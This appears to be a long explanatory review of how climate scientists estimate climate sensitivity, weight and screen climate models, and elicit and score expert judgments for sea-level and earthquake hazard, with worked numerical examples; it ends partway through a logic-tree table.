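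The largest step depends on how S is defined. To find a model's effective sensitivity, modellers plot N against warming for the 150 simulated years after carbon dioxide quadruples, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is λ, and the warming at which the line reaches zero, scaled to one doubling, is S. In most models the points follow a curve that flattens over the decades, so the fitted line starts below the true forcing. Lewis argues that anyone who calculates S by dividing the forcing by this slope must use the line's lower starting point as the forcing, and that the assessment used the full forcing instead, which made S about 16 percent too high for the process and historical evidence.

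Sherwood disagreed in the public review of Lewis's draft comment, saying that the team had not taken its feedbacks from slopes of this kind, so Lewis's change introduced an inconsistency instead of removing one. As a check, he noted that the assessment's feedbacks and forcing were close to the climate-model averages, and that its process evidence gave about 3.1 K, as the models do. The dispute accounts for at most 0.4 K of the median, and no measurement of the planet can resolve it.

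Sherwood conceded that the 2020 sampling method was "probably not optimal", though he said this had a negligible effect on the result. He also allowed that he and Forest might have been wrong about the pattern effect. Lewis's breakdown shows that they were wrong, since removing the two revisions they had singled out would change the median by less than 0.05 K and the top of the range by about 0.1 K. Sherwood then broadened the charge of selectivity, saying that Lewis had adopted the IPCC's newer values where they lowered S but not where they raised it, and had reduced the feedback from low clouds without increasing the feedback from high ones. Lewis replied that the direction of a revision is irrelevant if it improves the input.

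That is correct for any single revision, but every change of inputs in the table lowers S. This could mean either that the 2020 team erred on the high side throughout or that a critic searched harder for errors in one direction. Most of the inputs have a range of defensible values, so defending them one at a time doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be for other specialists to choose the inputs without knowing how each choice would change S.

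### Correcting ancient climates for their warming patterns

Newer temperature reconstructions have pushed estimates of S in the opposite direction. During the Pliocene warm period, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, the air held about as much carbon dioxide as it does today. The 2020 assessment estimated that the period was 3 K warmer than the preindustrial climate, but in recent reconstructions the difference is about 4 K. Earlier researchers inferred an S of 4.8 K from the warmer Pliocene estimate, and others got the same figure from a colder estimate of ice age temperatures.

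In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026), Cooper, Armour and colleagues accepted the higher estimate of Pliocene temperatures but argued that carbon dioxide explains less of the warmth. Smaller ice sheets and different land and vegetation warmed the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic especially strongly. Warming there reduces low cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Doubling carbon dioxide today would not produce the same pattern of warming, at least while the ice sheets remain.

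To measure the difference, Cooper and colleagues ran five atmosphere models with fixed sea-surface temperatures. One set of runs used the pattern expected from doubled carbon dioxide, and the others used reconstructions of the Pliocene. They kept all the forcings the same, so they could calculate λ for each pattern by dividing the change in N by the change in temperature. All five models had weaker stabilising feedbacks with the Pliocene patterns, by 0.37 on average, with a standard error of 0.32.

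In round figures, a Pliocene forcing of 3.9 and a warming of 4.1 K give a λ of about −1.0, and so an S of about 4 K. Correcting for the pattern changes λ to about −1.4 and S to about 2.9 K. In the full calculation from Pliocene evidence alone, the correction lowers the most likely S from 3.7 to 2.7 K. Combining this result with a similar correction for the ice age and the other evidence from 2020 gives a median of 2.8 K and a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0 K.

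A prior uniform in S would raise the top of that range to 4.6 K. The same change of prior added 1 K in the 2020 assessment, so the stronger evidence has reduced the influence of the prior. But the correction comes from models and involves judgment. Cooper and colleagues treated each model and each reconstruction as equally likely. The records from the Southern Ocean, which contribute much of the uncertainty, are sparse.

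The S inferred from the ice age depends strongly on the correction chosen. Sherwood and colleagues used the α term, which raised it, while Cooper and colleagues' pattern correction lowers it. Lewis also revised the ice-age cooling down to less than 5 K, and Cooper's team revised it up to 6 K, but both ended with a lower S than the assessment.

### What the satellites imply

Since 2001, satellites have measured how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it sends back to space. The difference, the energy imbalance N, has grown quickly, and two teams have compared it with climate models to see which sensitivities fit.

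Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared 37 models with satellite measurements of the trends in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a summary by CICERO, the Norwegian institute that led the work, reports that models with a sensitivity below 2.9 K showed too small an increase in absorbed sunlight. Models below 2.5 K could not match the satellite measurements even if they had underestimated the effect of cleaner air. The team concluded that values in the lower half of the IPCC's range are less likely.

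Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, looked at Earth's average energy imbalance from 2001 to 2025 as well as its trend. More sensitive models generally had a larger average imbalance, and those with a sensitivity of 3 to 5 K matched observations best. The trend was harder to match, with only 10 of the 30 models falling within the observed range. In most of the others, the imbalance grew too slowly.

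Too low a sensitivity in the models could explain the slow rise, but Bimpiri and colleagues think natural variability or wrongly applied forcings are more likely explanations, because the models simulated too large an imbalance at the start of the period and too small a one at the end. In the early 2000s the Pacific was in a cool phase that held down the real imbalance, so part of the later rise may be a recovery. They also found that a model can match the trend by accident. One Korean model reproduced it almost exactly, but only because its imbalance jumped in 2015, when the simulation switched from historical forcings to a future scenario. Before and after the jump it had hardly any trend.

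The two studies' interpretations of the trend differ, but both count against Lewis's median of 2.16 K. They are weaker evidence than the satellites' precision might suggest, because their estimates of S rely on a relationship among climate models. Sherwood and Forest caution that this kind of study can't produce reliable probabilities by itself, since the models share some errors.

### How the IPCC reached its range

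In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 K for climate sensitivity. It called 2.5 to 4 K "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 percent, and 2 to 5 K "very likely", which means at least 90 percent. It had only medium confidence in the upper bound of 5 K. Confidence is the IPCC's judgment of how far to trust a finding, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, and is expressed in words on a scale separate from probability.

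The panel is not allowed to do its own research, which limits how far it can combine results statistically. According to Sherwood and Forest, it approximately adopted the narrower range from the 2020 assessment and did not derive its own from a single formal calculation. Marvel and Webb explain that the panel judged separately how well each line of evidence supported the range. Confidence in the upper bound was only medium, largely because the lines of evidence did not all support the same upper bound.

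Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence can give a tighter upper bound than any single line would support, which is the benefit of combining them if the model is right. The panel instead lowered its confidence when the lines disagreed, so it was less exposed to the Twin Peaks problem. But nobody can rerun the panel's reasoning with one judgment changed, as Lewis and Cooper's team did with the 2020 calculation. Marvel and Webb add that neither the panel nor the 2020 team necessarily made clear how it had settled disagreements among its experts.

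They propose that future assessors agree on the model first and then ask each expert for priors on its parameters. All experts would start with equal weight, and those whose priors fitted the evidence badly would lose influence. In their example, an expert who is almost certain that λ is −3 has hardly any effect on the combined answer. The result would still depend on expert judgment, but readers could see how much each expert's judgment affected it.

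### How far the answers differ

The table compares the four estimates that come with full ranges, in kelvin.

| Estimate | Median or best estimate | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3.0 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.2 | 1.75–2.7 | 1.55–3.2 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8 | 2.4–3.4 | 2.1–4.0 |

Three of the four central values lie within 0.3 K of one another, and Lewis's is the outlier. Lewis puts the probability of values above 3.2 K at 5 percent, while the 2020 assessment puts it at nearly 50 percent, although both used almost the same equations and the same three lines of evidence. Changing the prior in the 2020 assessment moved the median by only 0.4 K. The choice and interpretation of evidence can therefore matter more than the prior, and can shift the centre of the estimate as well as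 the tail. All four ranges include values between 2.3 and 3.2 K, and none extends to the 10 K or more that a weakly constrained prior once allowed.

New data could settle some of these differences. Sherwood and Forest expect the most from satellite studies of clouds and from better evidence about the temperatures and forcings of past climates. The latter would be directly relevant to the dispute over ice-age cooling. More precise measurements of recent warming or of today's energy imbalance would add little, because their errors are already small compared with the uncertainty about aerosols and warming patterns. A longer satellite record should help more, since it will show whether the rapid rise in the imbalance was partly due to a swing in the Pacific.

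Other differences will be harder to remove. Scientists have essentially no observations of aerosols in the preindustrial atmosphere, so they will still have to infer part of the historical forcing. The disagreement over which forcing to pair with which slope is about consistency, and the choice of prior is about what an analyst may reasonably assume. Sherwood and Forest note that agreeing on a prior could narrow the published range considerably, even if nobody learned anything new about the climate.

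## How climate models are weighted and screened

The estimates of climate sensitivity compared so far use a few equations and a single global temperature. People who plan flood defences or study harvests need to know about rainfall and heat in particular places and decades, so they use full climate models. These divide the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and simulate the flows between them. Their results differ, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each model.

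### Ensembles and model democracy

A model ensemble is a set of models run on the same question. The best-known climate ensemble comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. In many studies the ensemble average matches the observed climate better than single models do, because some of the models' errors cancel out.

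Climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever models the modelling centres had available. These are not a random sample of all the models that scientists could reasonably build, so a result that appears in a fifth of them does not necessarily have a 20 percent probability.

The models are also related. As Katzenberger and colleagues describe, American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models all use the same scheme for how radiation passes through clouds, and several centres use the same ocean model. Some centres submit two versions of one model that differ only in resolution. Averaging can't remove an error that the models share, and agreement that comes from common code can look like independent confirmation.

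For years most researchers gave every model equal weight, a practice known as model democracy, or "one model, one vote". In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) explain that this practice assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, and that their spread represents the real uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds. The spread may be too wide if the ensemble includes unrealistic models, or too narrow if every model omits the same process, and nobody knows which. Researchers kept using equal weights mainly because they could not agree on a replacement.

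### The hot models of CMIP6

In the fifth phase of the project, CMIP5, the models' values of S ran from 2.1 to 4.7 K. This was close to the range the IPCC had reached from other evidence, so treating the models' spread as the uncertainty in S did little practical harm. In the next phase, CMIP6, the spread widened to 1.8 to 5.6 K, while Sherwood and colleagues were narrowing their estimated range for S.

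In *#NotAllModels* (2021), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt counted 8 models out of 50 with a climate sensitivity above 5 K. Most came from highly respected centres and simulated today's climate very well. Their sensitivity was high mainly because of their clouds, particularly over the Southern Ocean, where the cloud feedback was more positive than in earlier models. A model can therefore do well on most tests of the present climate and still have a sensitivity that is hard to reconcile with the climate of the distant past.

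In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped using the raw spread of models to project global temperature. It averaged three studies that had weighted the models by how well they reproduced past warming, then combined the result with an emulator, a much simpler model that it had tuned to its own assessed range for S. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest post by scientists, this lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the raw average, depending on emissions. That is 15 to 29 percent less warming relative to 2015–2020, although both projections used largely the same simulations.

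The panel published these adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers who needed local rainfall or daily extremes still had to use the raw models, and many continued to give each model equal weight. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged them to follow the IPCC's example. Their method, explained in the guest post, is a simple screen on the transient climate response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year for about 70 years. This response is lower than S because the deep ocean is still taking up heat.

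One screen keeps only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 K, the range that the IPCC considers likely. This discards about 40 percent of the ensemble, and the average of the remaining models closely matches the IPCC's adjusted global projection. Screening on climate sensitivity (S), with a range of 2.5 to 4 K, works about as well but discards 60 percent of the models.

The screen is easy to apply and check, but its limits depend on the judgments made in the IPCC's assessment. A "likely" range also leaves up to a third of the probability outside its limits, so the models that pass the screen can show what to expect in the middle of the distribution but not in its tails.

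### The weighting formula

A screen gives each model a weight of either one or zero. The formula that Knutti and colleagues proposed is more gradual. A model counts for less if it matches observations poorly, and also if it largely repeats another model:

w = e^(−(D/a)²) / (1 + Σ e^(−(d/b)²))

Here w is the model's weight before the analyst scales all the weights to add up to one. D is the distance between the model's results and the observations, d is its distance from another model, and the sum covers all the other models. The width a sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows, and the width b sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The denominator is 1 for a model with no similar models and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the two copies together get the weight that one would get alone.

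Suppose models A and B share most of their code and both project 5°C of warming, while C projects 3°C. D is 0.6 for A and B and 0.4 for C. A and B are 0.1 apart, and C is 2 away from both. Both widths are 0.5.

The numerator is e^(−1.44), or 0.24, for A and B, and e^(−0.64), or 0.53, for C. The denominator is 1 + e^(−0.04), or 1.96, for A and B, and almost 1 for C. A and B therefore get 0.12 each and C gets 0.53. After scaling, A and B together have 31 percent of the weight and C has 69 percent, which gives an average warming of 3.6°C. The table compares this with other ways of treating the same three models.

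| Rule | A and B together | C | Average warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one vote | 67% | 33% | 4.3 |
| Correction for similarity only | 50% | 50% | 4.0 |
| Full formula, a = 1 | 46% | 54% | 3.9 |
| Full formula, a = 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 3.6 |
| Full formula, a = 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Screen that drops A and B | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Full formula, a = 0.5, with the values of D swapped | 69% | 31% | 4.4 |

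To correct for similarity, the analyst has to judge only which models are copies, not which model is right. The width a matters more, because a large value brings the result close to the correction for similarity alone, while a small value gives almost all the weight to the best performer. In the last row, the analyst has tested the models on a different variable that A and B simulate better than C. The weighted average is then higher than the unweighted one, although the models' projections are unchanged.

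### Who chooses the widths and the tests

The analysts choose both the widths and the test variables. Knutti and colleagues write that "there is no objective way to best determine these parameters". They recommend publishing the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones and trying other tests and datasets.

Their example was September Arctic sea ice, where weighting all models equally is hard to defend. Some models have almost no ice today, while others have more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. The unweighted ensemble was inconclusive about the end of the century, but the weighted one pointed to Septembers nearly free of ice by 2100 under moderate emissions. Weighting on any one of their four test variables gave a decline similar to or faster than the unweighted average.

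To choose the width a, the researchers used a "perfect model" test. They treated one model as if it were the real planet, weighted the others by how well they matched its past, and checked whether the resulting 5 to 95 percent range contained its future. They repeated this with each model in turn. Such a range should contain the right answer about 90 percent of the time, and 0.37 was the smallest width that met this target. However, the test is too easy when the ensemble contains many related models. When the researchers allowed only one model per institution, the width rose to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20 percent wider. They kept 0.37, partly because the larger value might be too cautious.

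This procedure limits the analyst's freedom a good deal, since it rules out widths that would produce overconfident ranges. But it can't detect an error that all the models share, because every model used as a stand-in for the real planet has the same error.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied an updated version of the formula to 33 CMIP6 models. They had to decide how much the warming trend since 1980 should count. Of the variables they examined, it had the strongest relationship with future warming, but it was also the noisiest. Two runs of the same model with slightly different starting conditions could differ in trend about as much as two different models. The researchers gave the trend half the total score and divided the other half among patterns and variability in temperature and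 air pressure, because this mix did well in perfect model tests.

Under very high emissions, the weighting lowered average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C above the 1995–2014 level, with a 66 percent range of 3.1 to 4.6°C. Compared with equal weighting, the best-scoring model counted about four times as much, and each of the three worst counted less than a twentieth as much.

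Brunner and colleagues also tested the method by using previous-generation climate models as stand-ins for the real climate, leaving out models directly related to each stand-in. Weighting improved the typical projection by about 12 to 22 percent on a standard measure of forecast quality, but made it worse in about 15 percent of cases. In the worst case, the formula gave more weight to cooler models because of the stand-in's past climate, but the stand-in then warmed more than the unweighted average. The same could happen with the real climate. The method is still better supported than an untested judgment, because its users have some idea how often it fails.

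### Constraints from past warming

An emergent constraint also uses past observations to narrow the models' spread, but does not weight the models. Researchers plot each model as a point, with something measurable, such as recent warming, on one axis and the quantity they want to know on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers use the line to convert the observed value of the first quantity into an estimate of the second. The relationship is called "emergent" because it appears only across the ensemble.

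In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) used 31 CMIP6 models to test whether the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024 should raise estimates of sensitivity. They compared average temperatures in 1975–1985 with those in 2014–2024. Basic energy-balance theory gives a physical justification for the straight-line relationship they used between this warming and the transient response. They estimated a transient response of 1.81 K, with a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33 K, almost the same as the IPCC's estimate.

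Adding the years from 2020 to 2024 raised the central estimate by less than 0.05 K. The estimate was also about 0.1 K higher than in similar studies from 2019 and 2020, mainly because Boardman and colleagues used revised temperature records that show faster warming since 2000. The choice of dataset therefore mattered more than the addition of the record-warm years. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models around the line, which more accurate temperature measurements won't reduce.

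The method also assumes that the models don't share an error that biases the estimate. If they all fail to reproduce the slow warming of the eastern Pacific, which held down global temperatures, researchers will underestimate the real planet's sensitivity when they read it off the line fitted to the models.

### A test that favours the hotter models

Reto Knutti, who co-wrote both the 2017 formula and the study by Brunner and colleagues, also co-wrote a newer study with the opposite result, *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) describes two changes to how the team graded the models. The team first removed natural variability from the temperature record and found that this variability had reduced warming between 1981 and 2014, the period that earlier studies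 had used to judge the models. They then added a test against satellite measurements of absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat since 2001.

The models that did well on both tests had a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6 K, with a best estimate of 2.25 K. The best estimate is 25 percent above the IPCC's 1.8 K and outside the range that Hausfather and colleagues recommended for screening models. A researcher who applied their screen first would have excluded the models closest to the new estimate.

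Aris goes too far in presenting the discarded models as vindicated. Gergana Gyuleva, who led the study, says the result needs confirmation from other evidence. The climate scientist Drew Shindell welcomed the removal of natural variability but was not convinced that the radiation trends are a good measure of a model's quality. Bimpiri and colleagues found that a model can match the trend in the energy imbalance by accident, which supports his doubt. When Boardman and colleagues used data that run ten years past 2014, their estimate stayed at 1.81 K, which suggests that the higher figure depends heavily on the radiation test.

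A similar disagreement arose with the previous generation of models. Brown and Caldeira (2017), in *Greater future global warming inferred from Earth's recent energy budget*, found that constraining the models with observations raised projected end-of-century warming by 0.5°C, or about 15 percent, in the highest-emissions scenario. Past warming and the energy budget are both reasonable tests of a climate model, and the choice between them can change whether weighting raises or lowers the projection.

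The next generation of climate models, run for CMIP7, will let researchers test whether relationships they found in CMIP6 also hold in models they did not use to find them. The test will be only partial, because many of the new models will share code with the old ones. The first CMIP7 runs took place in spring 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

### Projections other than temperature

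A model that overstates global warming may still simulate rainfall well. In *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperature and tested how this affected other projections. The weighting reduced errors in regional temperature across most of the world. It also improved the projection of global average rainfall, but may have made its range too narrow. The benefit for regional rainfall varied from place to place. McDonnell and colleagues warn against weighting models by temperature alone.

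Researchers can avoid part of the problem by sorting results by warming level instead of by date. For example, they can compare rainfall across models at the point when each model's world has warmed by 2°C. A hot model reaches that point sooner, but its results for a world 2°C warmer can still be used. The IPCC used this approach for many of its maps. But a city planning a reservoir also needs to know when warming will reach 2°C, and that again depends on sensitivity.

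### What happens to the tail

The case for discounting hot models is strong when the aim is a best estimate. About 18 percent of CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity above 5 K, while the IPCC's assessment implies a probability of roughly 5 percent that sensitivity is that high. Treating the share of models as a probability will therefore exaggerate extreme heat, crop losses and other effects that grow with temperature.

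A strict screen creates the opposite problem, because it removes every model with a climate sensitivity above 5 K. For someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, the unlikely hot outcomes may matter more than the average. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that weighting can favour groups of similar models with mainstream results and penalise outliers that might be informative. In a guest post, Hausfather and colleagues recommend using the screened set for likely outcomes and a separate set of high-sensitivity models for studying tail risks.

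Gentler weighting can also keep every model. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* describes a method that searches for combinations of 16 models whose average climate sensitivity fits the assessed range. The weights mostly lie between 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.0625 under equal weighting, yet they lower projected warming under the highest emissions from about 5.5°C to about 5°C. The assessed range largely determines this result, so the projection can be no more objective than the assessment that supplied the range.

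The same is true of the separate set of hot models. Their physics lets analysts describe a world with a sensitivity of 5 K in far more detail than an expert could unaided. The models don't provide the probability of such a world, so analysts have to take it from the combined evidence on S, where the upper tail still depends heavily on the prior.

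## How expert judgments are elicited, combined and scored

When neither models nor records provide a probability, researchers often use expert elicitation. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to doing the science.

The ice-sheet models used to project sea-level rise, for example, leave out or simplify several processes that could speed up ice loss, and satellite records of the ice sheets cover only about 25 years. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore asked 22 specialists how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level.

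### The steps of an elicitation

The organisers first choose the experts. Bamber and colleagues looked for people who had published on ice sheets in roughly the previous five years, and tried to balance age, gender and specialism. Based on earlier studies, they expected a panel to need at least six people and to gain little from having more than 20. Four other experts couldn't attend, and five didn't wish to take part.

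The team then defined the quantities to be estimated. They specified two warming paths, to 2°C and to 5°C above preindustrial levels by 2100, so that ice specialists would not have to guess the climate sensitivity as well. For each path they asked about snowfall, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea, for three ice sheets at four dates. Four experts still misunderstood and counted all the ice discharged, although ice that already sits below sea level adds less to the ocean when it floats away. One of the four had a large weight in the final result, so the researchers corrected that expert's figures with an ice-sheet model. They also removed answers from two people who had misread the definitions or the baseline.

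The organisers then trained the experts by sending out sample questions, explaining the scoring, and giving a presentation on tail dependence, the tendency of one quantity to be extreme when another is. The experts discussed the questions together but answered them privately, giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. A 95th percentile of 40 cm means that the expert sees a 5 percent chance of the true value exceeding 40 cm. On the second day the organisers showed the panel its provisional combined results, and few experts changed their answers.

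The last step is to combine the experts' answers. In one approach, SHELF, the experts discuss their differences until they settle on a single distribution. Other analysts calculate a weighted average, with equal weights or weights based on past performance. They average the probabilities, not the percentiles. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, averaging the percentiles would give 45 to 55, a range that both experts consider very unlikely.

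There is little evidence about which elicitation procedure works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that the recommendations on almost every choice of method lacked empirical support. It still advises asking experts for quantities they might observe directly.

### Overconfidence and anchoring

Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) discusses the mental shortcuts that distort experts' answers. The best documented result is overconfidence, which makes the ranges people give too narrow. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites historical estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron as examples of overconfidence among physicists.

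A related problem is anchoring, where a person who starts from a best guess tends to adjust it too little when estimating extremes. The sample questions for the ice-sheet workshops put the 5th and 95th percentiles before the median, which may help because experts have to consider extreme outcomes before writing down a central figure.

Good questionnaires don't eliminate overconfidence. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reviewed 33 applications between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. This is the main argument for testing experts before relying on them.

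### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke, who also worked on the ice-sheet study, developed the best-known test. Experts answer seed questions, which are questions from their field that the analyst knows the answers to but they do not. One seed question in an earlier ice-sheet study was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/10.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. The analyst finds the share s of the N true answers that fell into each interval and measures the mismatch, using the formulas set out by Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*:

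T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum, and T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score C is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C ranges from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

Calibration alone would not reward an expert for being precise, so the model adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, with a 10 percent margin at each end. If r is the fraction of this interval that each of the expert's four intervals covers, the information score is

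I = Σ p ln(p/r)

averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly and rises as the expert concentrates it. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off.

Suppose a cautious expert and a bold one answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the interval always runs from 0 to 100 and each expert's three percentiles stay the same across questions.

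| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch T | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Calibration C | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information I | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.187 | 0.016 |
| Weight | 92% | 8% |

The bold expert is five times as informative as the cautious one, but half the true answers fell outside the bold expert's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them, so the cautious expert gets almost all the weight. Real panels show the same pattern. In the ice-sheet study, calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and information scores by only a factor of three.

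If one of the true answers had been 59 instead of 61, the cautious expert's scores would stay the same, but the bold expert's calibration score would rise to 0.10 and that expert's weight to 38 percent. If both experts gave their usual percentiles for the quantity the analyst wants to know, the combined probability that it exceeds 60 would fall from 33 to 24 percent. With ten seed questions, chance can change the answer substantially. The statistician Robert Clemen has suggested that the model probably needs more than ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). More questions take more of the experts' time.

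### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions used to set those weights.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because a method has an advantage on the questions used to tune it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to similar comparisons. Success was also measured by C × I, the formula that Cooke's model uses to set the weights, which may favour that model further.

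Cross-validation removes the first advantage, because the analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the combined answers on the others. When 80 percent of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights still scored better overall than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. They scored better because their ranges were narrower. Their calibration on the held-out questions was worse than that of equal weights, so an engineer who mainly fears rare extremes could reasonably prefer equal weights.

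Calleo points out that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent, although analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One surprise, such as an unusually warm summer, can then push many of the true answers outside an expert's ranges. In simulations with related questions, a test based on the usual score rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

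The effect on real weights is smaller but not negligible. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies, assuming that dependence had reduced the effective number of questions by a fifth to a half. In 29 to 44 percent of the studies, more than 5 percent of the weight then moved between experts.

### Sea-level rise by 2100

In the ice-sheet study, the experts answered 16 seed questions. Eight experts had calibration scores above the cut-off of 0.01, and the published result used only their answers. A higher cut-off would have given the best combined score but kept only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower one because it kept experts from both the US and British workshops, which made the ranges somewhat wider. Dropping any single expert or seed question made little difference to the combined scores.

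The choice between performance weights and equal weights can matter much more. Before the workshops, the researchers ran a pilot with nine experts from a 2012 panel, who considered 3°C of warming by 2100. The table gives the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in centimetres.

| How the pilot combined its experts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, nine experts | 24 | 58 | 112 |
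| Performance weights, two experts | 7 | 31 | 72 |
| Performance weights, with tail dependence | 7 | 29 | 79 |

Here the weighting rule nearly halves the median and lowers the upper figure by 40 cm, even though the experts' answers are the same. Allowing for the chance that several parts of the ice behave unexpectedly at the same time adds back 7 cm.

For the 2018 workshops, Bamber and colleagues reported a median ice sheet contribution to sea level rise of 26 cm by 2100 with 2°C of warming and 51 cm with 5°C. The 95th percentiles were 81 and 178 cm. After including mountain glaciers, water stored on land and the expansion of warming seawater, they estimated a total rise of 111 cm with 5°C of warming, with a 90 percent range of 62 to 238 cm.

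For a given amount of warming, the experts expected a stronger response from the ice than they had in 2012, and they gave wider uncertainty ranges. Bamber and colleagues think this reflects new research, including work on marine ice cliff instability, a proposed process in which tall ice cliffs collapse one after another once the floating shelves in front of them are gone.

The sea-level chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, *AR6 WGI Chapter 09*, kept these figures separate from its main projections. Its "likely" range includes only processes it could project with at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, it also ran the calculation with the ice-sheet part replaced by the panel's judgments, and separately by an Antarctic model that includes ice-cliff collapse. The table gives the total rise by 2100 in metres above the 1995–2014 level.

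| Basis for the ice sheets | Median | 17th–83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Processes with medium confidence | 0.77 | 0.63–1.02 |
| Model with ice-cliff collapse | 0.99 | 0.82–1.19 |
| Bamber's expert panel | 1.01 | 0.70–1.61 |
| Combined low-confidence projection | 0.88 | 0.63–1.61 |

Using the expert panel's judgments raises the median by 0.24 m and the upper end by 0.59 m. The choice of prior for climate sensitivity likewise affected the tail more than the centre. The IPCC gave no "very likely" range for sea level because the poorly understood processes could add so much. A city planning for the worst 5 percent of outcomes has only the low-confidence projection, whose 95th percentile is 2.3 m.

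The IPCC notes that the expert panel and the ice-cliff model give consistent ranges for Antarctica. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the experts knew the ice-cliff research and one of them, Rob DeConto, helped develop it.

Even fitting a full probability curve to three percentiles can affect the tail. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* fitted uniform, beta and normal curves to expert assessments of Antarctica and found that the projections depended considerably on the choice of curve, particularly at the extremes.

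### Earthquake hazard at nuclear sites

Nuclear plant designers need the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Earthquake specialists often disagree about which model to use, so analysts draw a logic tree. Each fork is an open question, each branch is a possible answer, and experts give the branches at each fork weights that add up to one.

Suppose experts disagree about whether a fault can produce a magnitude 7 earthquake or only a magnitude 6, and they assign a weight of 0.3 to magnitude 7 and 0.7 to magnitude 6. They also assign weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to X and Y, two models of how shaking fades with distance. Multiplying the weights in each combination gives its share of the total weight, so magnitude 7 with model X gets 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

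| Path | Weight | Strong shaking per million years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6, model X | 0.42 | 10 | 4 |
| Magnitude 6, model Y | 0.28 | 40 | 11 |
| Magnitude 7, model X | 0.18 | 100 | 18 |
| Magnitude 7, model Y | 0.12 | 500 | 60 |

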